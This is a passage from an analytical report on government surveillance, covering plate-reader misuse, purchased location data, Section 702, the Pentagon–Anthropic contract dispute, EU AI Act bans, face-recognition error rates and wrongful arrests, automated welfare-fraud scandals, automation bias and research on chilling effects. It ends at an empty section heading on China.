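Audits can miss deliberate misuse. Atlanta's police checked 115,578 of their searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review. That rate may understate misuse, because an audit finds only searches that look wrong in the log, and an officer who is stalking a former partner can type in a plausible case number. The Institute for Justice, a civil rights law firm, has identified at least 20 cases in which police used plate readers to stalk romantic interests. In most of them the victim, not an audit, alerted the department. The firm's lawyer Michael Soyfer therefore told Silva that the known cases were probably a small part of the total.

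Limiting the number of users is simpler. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, cut the number of staff who can use Flock from 124 to 24 after it discovered misuse. But these controls all target officers who break the rules. They do little about function creep, because the rules may allow an officer to search for protesters' cars.

Police and many officials value the cameras. Dunwoody's mayor, Lynn Deutsch, says that they have reduced crime there, although crime could have fallen for other reasons. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama told the September hearing that she had seen the cameras help save people in danger and had also seen abuse. One witness at the hearing was a Florida woman who had been jailed for a crash she had nothing to do with, partly because a Flock camera had photographed her car a few miles away.

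Towns can still back out, and *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) cites a campaign website's count of more than 130 cities that have done so. That is only about 2% of the communities in the Washington Post's count, but the company is under some pressure, and in December it announced that it would cut 28% of its staff. Function creep can therefore be reversed, but a city has to vote to end its contract, even though the new uses of its cameras never needed a vote.

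Members of the House have introduced at least four bills on such cameras. One would require federal agencies to get a warrant before using data from local Flock cameras, except in emergencies. The Institute for Justice has drafted a similar model law, and its legislative counsel told the Senate that a warrant requirement would not prevent police from finding a missing child or a stolen car.

### Location and browsing data for sale

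Federal agencies can track phones by buying the data, without the cameras that police need to track cars. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that it generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company. A 1986 law also stops phone and internet companies from simply handing customer records to the government.

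Neither rule was written for a data broker. The weather app on Anna's phone isn't a phone company, and nobody forces the broker to sell. Government lawyers argue that buying data on the open market isn't a search, since any advertiser could buy the same data, so an agency can do it without a judge's approval.

In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data, including data from devices in the United States, and that it did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant for this. An internal rule did limit searches of the American data. Staff needed permission, which the agency said they had received only five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. These records show which addresses a device has connected to, but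 not what the user read or wrote there.

In January 2022, a panel of senior advisers reported on such purchases to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Director's office published a declassified version in June 2023. The panel found the bought data valuable for intelligence work, but also found that it covered nearly everyone and was sensitive enough that agencies could once have obtained it, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. The panel warned that the data could be used for blackmail, stalking and harassment, and that removing names does not reliably protect people. The agencies did not fully know what they were buying, so the panel recommended that they start by cataloguing it.

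The panel also observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that phones had led to the same result without its involvement. Companies collected the data to sell advertisements, and the government then bought it, which is function creep on a much larger scale than Flock's. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to end these purchases, passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

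### Were analysts the bottleneck?

Governments have collected large amounts of data for years, but most people have noticed little effect. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how much the agency was gathering. James Ball, a journalist who worked on the Guardian's reporting of the leaks, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that people noticed little because the NSA could not analyse it all. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could point to one success, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. London has cameras everywhere, he adds, but nobody watches what they record.

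On this view, the difficulty of analysing data used to limit surveillance, and AI has removed that limit. Language models can now connect a protester's social media account to a real name, summarise the person's contacts and advise police where to find them. Ball concludes that only policy and budgets now determine whether surveillance becomes all-pervasive. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that people still enjoy their liberties because of "the good fortune of incompetence".

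The arithmetic supports Ball's view on whole populations. A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of footage a day. Watching it all would take 30,000 people, each viewing one screen for an eight-hour shift. Software can describe and index the video without any human watchers. AI can also now compile a dossier from written records for about $100, without clerks.

His account of the past is less convincing, because the NSA's poor results don't show that it had too few analysts. Terrorist plots are very rare, and if the phone records contained hardly any trace of them, a thousand times as many analysts would have found few more plots and many false leads. AI can't find evidence that isn't in the data, but it may help much more with listing everyone who criticises the government, because critics are numerous and often say what they think in public.

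The Flock cases also suggest that access to data can matter more than the ability to analyze it. An officer can track an ex-girlfriend with one license plate number and one search, and local police can look up a car for ICE without a language model. These abuses became possible because the cameras were installed and the databases were connected.

A government also needs staff to act on the analysis. If an AI produces a million names, someone still has to arrest the suspects, hold them and bring cases to court. It can get around this by using punishments that need fewer staff, such as cancelling a permit or a benefit, or by arresting a few people and letting the others worry. So Ball is probably right that the shortage of analysts was an important protection for ordinary people, but wrong to suggest that policy and money are the only protections left.

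### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic openly disputed what a government may do with such tools. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Defence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

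Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from the later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th.

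In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two refusals. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but current AI was not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the department on improving its reliability.

He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle. Where such surveillance is legal, he argued, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. A powerful AI can combine these records automatically for everyone at once. Congress and the courts decided what the government could look at when they could still assume that nobody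 would have time to look at all of it.

Before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. There is a serious argument for this position, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and a commander would not want to find out during an operation that a supplier reads an ambiguous clause differently.

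Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that existing law already made the disputed uses unlikely. The defence intelligence agencies do have to follow detailed rules on collecting information about Americans. If Daniels is right, the two sides were fighting over uses that would rarely have happened, and either could have given way without losing much.

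But Parnell and Amodei seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. Tapping millions of Americans' phones without a warrant would be illegal, as Parnell said. Amodei's example was buying location records on millions of Americans and asking a model to summarise them, which is probably legal. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and soon amended it to rule out the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. The amendment would have been unnecessary if the law had clearly prohibited using purchased data this way.

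The Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

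Anthropic sued, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against it two to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's arguments, including that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with a Northern California court's ruling on a parallel designation.

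The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a win for Anthropic would leave the surveillance question open, because the case is about how the government may exclude a supplier. A supplier's refusal also protects people only while no comparable model is available on looser terms.

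### Section 702 and the fight over warrants

Congress has a similar dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The agencies don't need a warrant for each target. When a target in Karachi emails someone in Ohio, the agencies get both sides of the exchange. The FBI can later search the collected messages for the person in Ohio, again without a warrant. Critics regard this as function creep because the government collects the messages to learn about foreigners and then uses some of them to investigate Americans.

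Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection did not stop. A special court approves certifications for the collection for a year at a time, and the law lets each one run its full term, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court approved the current certification in March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, and companies must still comply.

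In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore and extend the law. Supporters want to add the extension to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) points out that the Democratic majority elected in November would probably reform the programme, which may explain the hurry. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are pushing for renewal before the new members arrive. Both articles come from publications that oppose the programme. As of 18 November, it was undecided whether the defence bill would include the extension.

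The main alternative is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill. It would require a warrant before officials read Americans' messages in the Section 702 collection, except in emergencies. It would also stop agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get it, which would close most of the gap that Amodei complained about.

Opponents believe the warrant rule would hurt government investigations. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2023 that it would in practice ban the searches. An agent must show probable cause to get a warrant, but the FBI often searches the collection early in a case, when it has only a tip. It also searches for some Americans who aren't suspects, to warn them that a foreign hacker or assassin is targeting them. Wray argued that even when the FBI could show probable cause, it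 might not have time to prepare the application.

Supporters of a warrant rule answer that emergencies are exempt and that a potential victim can consent to a search. They can also point out that the FBI has managed with far fewer searches since it tightened its rules. It reported about 5,500 searches for Americans in 2024, down from around three million in 2021. Opponents say the same figures show that the FBI has already reformed itself. It is hard for outsiders to judge how many cases the FBI would lose under a warrant rule, because most of the examples are secret. In April 2024, an amendment with a similar requirement failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

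The case for a warrant has probably become stronger since then. An agent who had to type each search and read the results could examine only a limited number of people, but a language model could work through the whole collection. Requiring a reason for each person searched would restore a limit on how many people are examined.

### What the European Union bans

The European Union has gone further and banned some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI, an American company, built its business on such a database. The ban applies when the pictures are collected, before anyone has a database to share or repurpose.

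The Act also prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public places, which means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. They must get approval from a judge or an independent authority first, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent.

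These bans have large gaps. They don't apply to military or national security uses, and the Act is more lenient about searching recorded footage than about live matching, though a recording can reveal just as much about where someone went. They also don't cover number plates, because a plate is not a feature of a person's body. A European version of Flock would instead be subject to data protection law, which includes a principle called purpose limitation. Under this principle, police may reuse data for a new purpose only if a law authorises it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. A parliament can still allow function creep by passing a broad law, but somebody must decide on the new use and defend it.

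## What small error rates do when whole populations are screened

The exceptions to the European ban let police scan a crowd for a few people. Almost everyone who walks past the camera is someone the police aren't looking for, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

An officer looking at an alert needs to know the system's precision, or how often its flags are right. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system flags. The base rate is the share of the population that has the property.

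### How to work out precision

Suppose a system screens N people and a share b of them are wanted. With recall r, it correctly flags N × b × r people. With a false positive rate f, it wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If a country screens 50 million people for 1,000 fugitives using a system with 90% recall, it will find 900 of them. If the system's false positive rate is 0.1%, it will also flag about 50,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fugitives, is then 900 out of about 50,900, or less than 2%. The maker could truthfully advertise that the system clears 99.9% of innocent people, even though about 98 of every 100 alerts would flag an innocent person.

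Better recall would hardly help, since even a system that found all 1,000 fugitives would have a precision of only 2%. Lowering the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would help much more, because the system would then flag about 500 innocent people and precision would rise to 64%. When the property is rare, correct flags outnumber false ones only if the false positive rate is below b × r, which here is about 1 in 55,600.

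The false positive rate depends partly on the operator's settings. Face-matching software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the operator chooses the minimum score that triggers an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more missed fugitives.

### Live face recognition in London

The published results of the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, are a good test of this arithmetic. The force puts cameras in a busy street, usually on a van, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist of roughly 18,000 people. Officers look at each alert and decide whether to stop the person. If a face matches nobody, the system deletes that face's data at once.

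The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a total of about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests between 6 January and 16 October. Officers confirmed 17 of the alerts as false, which gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 270,000 faces and a precision of 99.4%. The force counts about 50 other alerts as true but never confirmed them. If all of those were also false, precision would still be nearly 98%.

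London does much better than the imaginary country because its false positive rate is far lower and its base rate is far higher, since about one face in 1,600 set off a correct alert. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Setting | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million people, 1,000 wanted | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 50 million people, 1,000 wanted | 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
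| 50 million people, 1,000 wanted | London's, 1 in 270,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| London streets, 2026 | 1 in 1,000 (hypothetical) | 2,860 | 4,650 | 38% |
| London streets, 2026 | 1 in 270,000 (actual) | 2,860 | 17 | 99.4% |

A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is the highest that the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises forces to accept in most situations. A force that only just met this standard on London's streets would stop more wrong people than right ones. The Met's early results were worse. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 87.5% of the force's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025.

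Camera location also matters. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned more than 470,000 people, leading to over 170 arrests and one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and also had one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology. The two trials made mistakes at about the same rate, but the rail trial produced almost no benefit, perhaps because fewer wanted people take those trains or because the watchlists differed.

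The Met's record doesn't include recall, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* explains that a force can measure recall only by putting people, such as its own staff, on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

### The police case, and who gets stopped

Police argue that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise spend weeks looking for, or never find. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests from the start of 2024 to April 2026, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 had been wanted for nearly ten years. In The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), Lindsey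 Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met and nationally, said the cameras had picked out a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl, and he is now back in prison.

False alerts have done comparatively little damage so far. There were ten in the year to September 2025. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers didn't stop four of the people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert. This is a strong case for the technology as London uses it now. The force also credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime, but this is weaker evidence because a comparison with the year before can't separate the cameras' effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

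Eight of those ten false alerts were for black people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That reply is hard to accept, because even if black people had made up 40% of the faces scanned, about three times their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The imbalance would not be statistically significant only if about half the people scanned were black. Ten cases are still too few to show how large the difference is. Another force, Essex Police, paused its live face recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

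A false match can be serious even when the stop is short. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, to his brother, who was on the watchlist and on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court's judgment on the Met's policy, records that the officers doubted the match but made Thompson prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met paid him a settlement, and the court later found its current policy lawful. The claimants had not asked whether scanning everyone is proportionate, so the judges considered only whether the policy leaves officers too much discretion.

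### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police mostly use face recognition to search a large database for faces similar to that of an unknown suspect, whose picture often comes from a security camera. They may then arrest someone who lives a thousand miles from the crime and doesn't know the reason for the arrest.

Base rates also matter when police search a database of photographs for one culprit. If they search ten million photographs at a setting where one stranger in a million is wrongly matched, they should expect about ten innocent lookalikes. If the search also flags the culprit, each of the eleven matches has about a 9% chance of being right. Every match is wrong if the culprit isn't in the database. A bigger database produces more lookalikes, and some of them resemble the culprit more closely.

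In June 2026 Robert Dillon sued two Florida sheriffs and the city of Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida's complaint, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), alleges that police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a young child at a McDonald's because facial recognition software had picked him out. The system reported a "93% match". *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* explains that such a score is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Dillon also alleges that when police applied for the warrant, they hid evidence that he couldn't have committed the crime.

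Other people were jailed for months. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Kimberlee Williams also spent six months in jail over a case in Maryland, where she had never been.

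ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* puts the number of known cases at 15, including Dillon's, though Tom's Hardware had called Lipps at least the ninth. Fifteen is few for a country the size of the United States, but the true number is surely higher because defendants often can't find out that software was involved. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* accuses the Maryland police of concealing its use from the court in Williams's case.

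In all three cases a simple check, such as asking where the suspect had been that day, could have prevented the arrest. London's low error rate is a poor guide to the risk in Florida, because a London officer can look at the driving licence of the person standing there, while an American detective may have only two photographs that look alike.

### When the flag is the penalty

Police have to persuade a court before they can punish anyone, but some governments have built systems in which a flag results in a debt or an accusation of fraud that the person has to disprove.

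Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The scheme divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A student might earn A$13,000 from July to December, lose the job, claim benefits from January and truthfully report earning nothing. The average is A$500 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Unless the student had old payslips to prove otherwise, the scheme would treat them as owing the government money.

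Averaging works for people with steady wages but fails for nearly everyone whose income goes up and down, including many people on benefits, so the error isn't random in the way an unlucky resemblance is. A Senate committee reported in 2017 that the automated scheme reached about 20,000 discrepancies a week, roughly as many as human investigators had handled in a year.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A debt based only on averaging had no basis in law, so in the legal sense the error rate was 100%, though some of these people may have been overpaid. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme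 "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that in 2014, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice against averaging.

Michigan's system, MiDAS, accused people of fraud outright. From October 2013 it compared unemployment claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two didn't match. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically classify the case as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

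Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) describes the state agency's later review of its decisions up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 such cases found that 93% were wrong. Michigan refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a further settlement of $20 million.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A model can also be biased without such an input, as when a health-care algorithm uses past spending as a measure of need.

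The score only selected people for a check. A strict reading of the law ruined them, because a parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs had to pay back the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. An error rate would leave out much of this harm, since some of the parents had made a real mistake, such as a missing signature, but the penalty was far out of proportion to it. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each is entitled to at least €30,000.

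Robodebt calculated debts by division, and MiDAS followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, so we shouldn't blame AI for these two disasters or expect that better AI would have prevented them. In all three countries, people in charge chose a harsh rule and made the accused prove their innocence. In Australia and Michigan, software then applied the rule faster than anyone could hear appeals. Machine learning does make errors harder to find. A patient claimant could redo Robodebt's sum and show where it went wrong, but neither a Dutch parent nor the official who received the parent's risk score could check it that way.

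### Why a human check often fails

The usual remedy is to have a person review each flag before anyone acts on it. In principle, if reviewers of the 50,900 flags in the first example threw out 99% of the false ones and kept all the true ones, precision would rise from under 2% to 64%.

Real reviewers often do much less, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

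Real decisions in Michigan showed a similar result. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings of fraud, and 44% of those were wrong. That error rate is lower than the 85% for fully automated findings, possibly only because staff handled different cases, but it is still terrible for a human safeguard.

Some of the reasons reviewers approve wrong flags have little to do with gullibility. A reviewer with a hundred cases to finish by five o'clock can't investigate each one. Rejecting a correct flag may end a career, while approving a wrong one looks like following procedure. Good software also makes errors harder to spot. Only about one in 170 London alerts is false, so an officer could go months without seeing one.

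A detective's check of the match may also add no new evidence. The suspect's picture and the software's best match will look alike, because the software selects for resemblance. An eyewitness who picks the same face out of a line-up may be making the same mistake. The software, the detective and the witness can then all appear to confirm a match that rests on a single resemblance. A bank record or a phone call to the suspect's employer is a better check than looking at the photographs again.

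Thompson's case shows a different failure. The officers doubted the match but still expected him to resolve that doubt. A human check protects people only if the reviewer can let someone go when in doubt.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act tries to deal with many of these failures in systems it classes as "high-risk". These include most remote face recognition that the Act doesn't ban, and AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check their data for bias, keep logs and documentation, and state how accurate the system is. They must also design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act requires that this person be made aware of automation bias. Before using such a system, public bodies must assess how it could affect people's rights.

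Another rule for remote face recognition bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can exempt the police and border authorities, which would remove it from many of the cases where a mistake does the most harm. Two people who look at the same pair of photographs may also both confirm a false match for the same bad reason.

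None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act would cover a model like the Dutch one, but probably not Robodebt or MiDAS, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Europe's older data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful for those systems because it restricts important decisions made solely by automated means, whatever the technique. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives people a right to human review. An authority might try to avoid these rules by having an official approve each result without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in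 a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily.

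## How surveillance affects dissent and the survival of governments

Surveillance can do harm even when the software makes no mistakes and the police arrest nobody. Anna, the nurse whose car passes a plate reader on her way to work, may skip a protest because someone could later find out that she drove to it. If enough people do the same, the protest fails and an unpopular government may survive. People who fear this outcome claim that being watched changes what people do, that AI surveillance helps governments suppress protest, and that it could eventually make a tyranny permanent. There is good evidence that being watched has a small effect on behaviour, and reasonable evidence from China that AI surveillance helps suppress protest. The claim about permanent tyranny rests mostly on argument.

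### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful for fear of getting into trouble. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't say or read. In 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to army surveillance because the complainants alleged only a "subjective" chill and no specific harm.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in June 2013 gave researchers a date to test. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He added up their views for each of 32 months, 81 million in all, and fitted this equation:

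views = b0 + b1 × month + b2 × after + b3 × months since June 2013 + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so b2 measures a sudden drop and b3 measures a change in the trend. The term b1 measures growth that was already happening.

Views dropped immediately by about 995,000, or more than 30% of the total for May. However, heavy traffic to the article on Hamas during two wars in Gaza had distorted the trend lines. When Penney excluded that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of 26,000 a month. Only the analysis without that article shows evidence of a lasting effect.

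Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% that June, so some of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones, which could explain part of the long decline. Penney showed that Wikipedia's total traffic kept growing, but that total included phone views.

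His comparison with articles about security agencies is more useful, since their readers were presumably moving to phones too. Views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26%, and views of the security-agency articles fell by 19%. Correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the last changed these figures to 25% and 7%. Views of articles about infrastructure barely changed. A chilling effect is therefore likely, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method.

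*Snowden's disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* (Guo, 2016) suggests another possible explanation, that the news distracted readers. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have made interest in terrorism unusually high just before the disclosures. Neither explanation fits the Google data as well as fear of surveillance does. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied searches in 41 countries and found a drop of about 5% for sensitive terms, including personally embarrassing terms with no link to terrorism.

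### Experiments on self-censorship

Experiments avoid the problem of coincidental news because the researchers randomly choose who is reminded of surveillance. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a news article on a sensitive subject such as online dating, and 70% of the time, at random, the article also dealt with data tracking.

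After the tracking prompts, people's comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23%. These effects are small, but the prompts were minor and the participants already felt watched.

The two versions of an article sometimes differed in more than tracking. One ordinary article covered new abortion bans in American states, while its counterpart described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used in connection with the bans. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about a specific danger. There is also little evidence that the effect builds up, since people who happened to receive more tracking prompts were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing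 opinions or personal details.

Earlier work suggested that some groups are easier to silence. In Slate (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff described an experiment in which a reminder of surveillance made people less willing to express political views if they thought most Americans disagreed with them. It had the same effect on people who believed the surveillance was necessary. Penney's survey of more than 1,200 Americans, which he summarised in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), suggested that women and young people may be affected more than others. Festic and colleagues found that women were less comfortable overall, but found no evidence that the reminders affected them more than they affected men.

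Dissent can have much worse consequences in a dictatorship. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government had killed and arrested protesters the year before. About 30% declined to answer sensitive political questions. A short reminder that the government could access their online activity raised that share by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was clearest on a question about whether protest is justified. Promising encryption didn't make people more open.

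The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who follow foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that well-informed people have a better idea of which answers are dangerous. But people who don't follow foreign media refused more often to begin with, so the reminder may have had less room to increase their refusals.

Some studies find no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which learning about data collection made no significant difference. They also cite a two-wave survey of 504 people in Hong Kong around the time of its national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy and participating more in politics.

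*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models dissent as a contest in which people weigh speaking out against the risk of punishment, while the authorities adjust their surveillance and penalties. In the model, some policy is harsh enough to silence everyone in any given population. But an authority that starts out moderate and tightens gradually may never reach that policy if people are willing to accept punishment early on, because punishing them is a burden on the authority.

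### From silence to failed protests

A small chilling effect can greatly shrink a protest or not affect it at all. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in 1978 using a hypothetical crowd of 100 people. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If surveillance makes the second person wait for two others instead of one, nobody joins the first. If several people were willing to protest alone, the same change would make no difference.

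Surveillance can also damage the trust that organisers depend on. *I started seeing shadows everywhere* (Stevens et al., 2023) found that it did so among human rights defenders in Zimbabwe and made it harder for them to organise. Surveys of individuals mostly miss this, because a person may be willing to speak but unable to find anyone who will risk meeting them.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

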